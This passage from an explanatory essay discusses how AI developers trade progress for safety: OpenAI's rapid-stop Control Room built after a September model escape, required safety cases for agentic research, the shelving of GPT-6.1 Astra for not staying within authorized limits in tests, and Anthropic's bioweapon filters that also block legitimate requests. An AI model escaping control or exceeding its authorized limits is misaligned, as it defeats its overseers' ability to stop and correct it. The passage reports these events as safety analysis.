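The second pause followed the escape on September 20. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models offline. OpenAI has since built a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September, stopping the run took about two and a half hours. If Control Room fails, the models it covers cannot run. A developer can more easily act on weak evidence when a stop takes seconds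 and affects one task, because a false alarm then interrupts little work.

A developer also needs grounds for resuming training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. According to The Insider, every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. Such documents force researchers to set out their reasons, but the people who approve the documents still need to know how much risk is acceptable.

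OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits during internal tests. In November, OpenAI named the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is a clearer case than the pauses in training because the company gave up a public launch over behavior it had seen in its own tests. In a policy statement, OpenAI also promises to argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

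These cases show that developers will sometimes give up weeks or months of progress. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would treat the last part of its risk, because each company had found a specific fault or a missing safeguard. None of them announced a delay to reduce a risk that it already considered acceptable.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons come closer to that. In the same reply, Amodei writes that the company wants "zero tolerance" for this threat. The filters miss so little that they also block many legitimate requests, despite months of work to improve them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The tolerance is not literally zero, because the filters still miss something. But Anthropic has repeatedly accepted a less useful product in exchange for a small further reduction in risk, in a field where it particularly wants customers.
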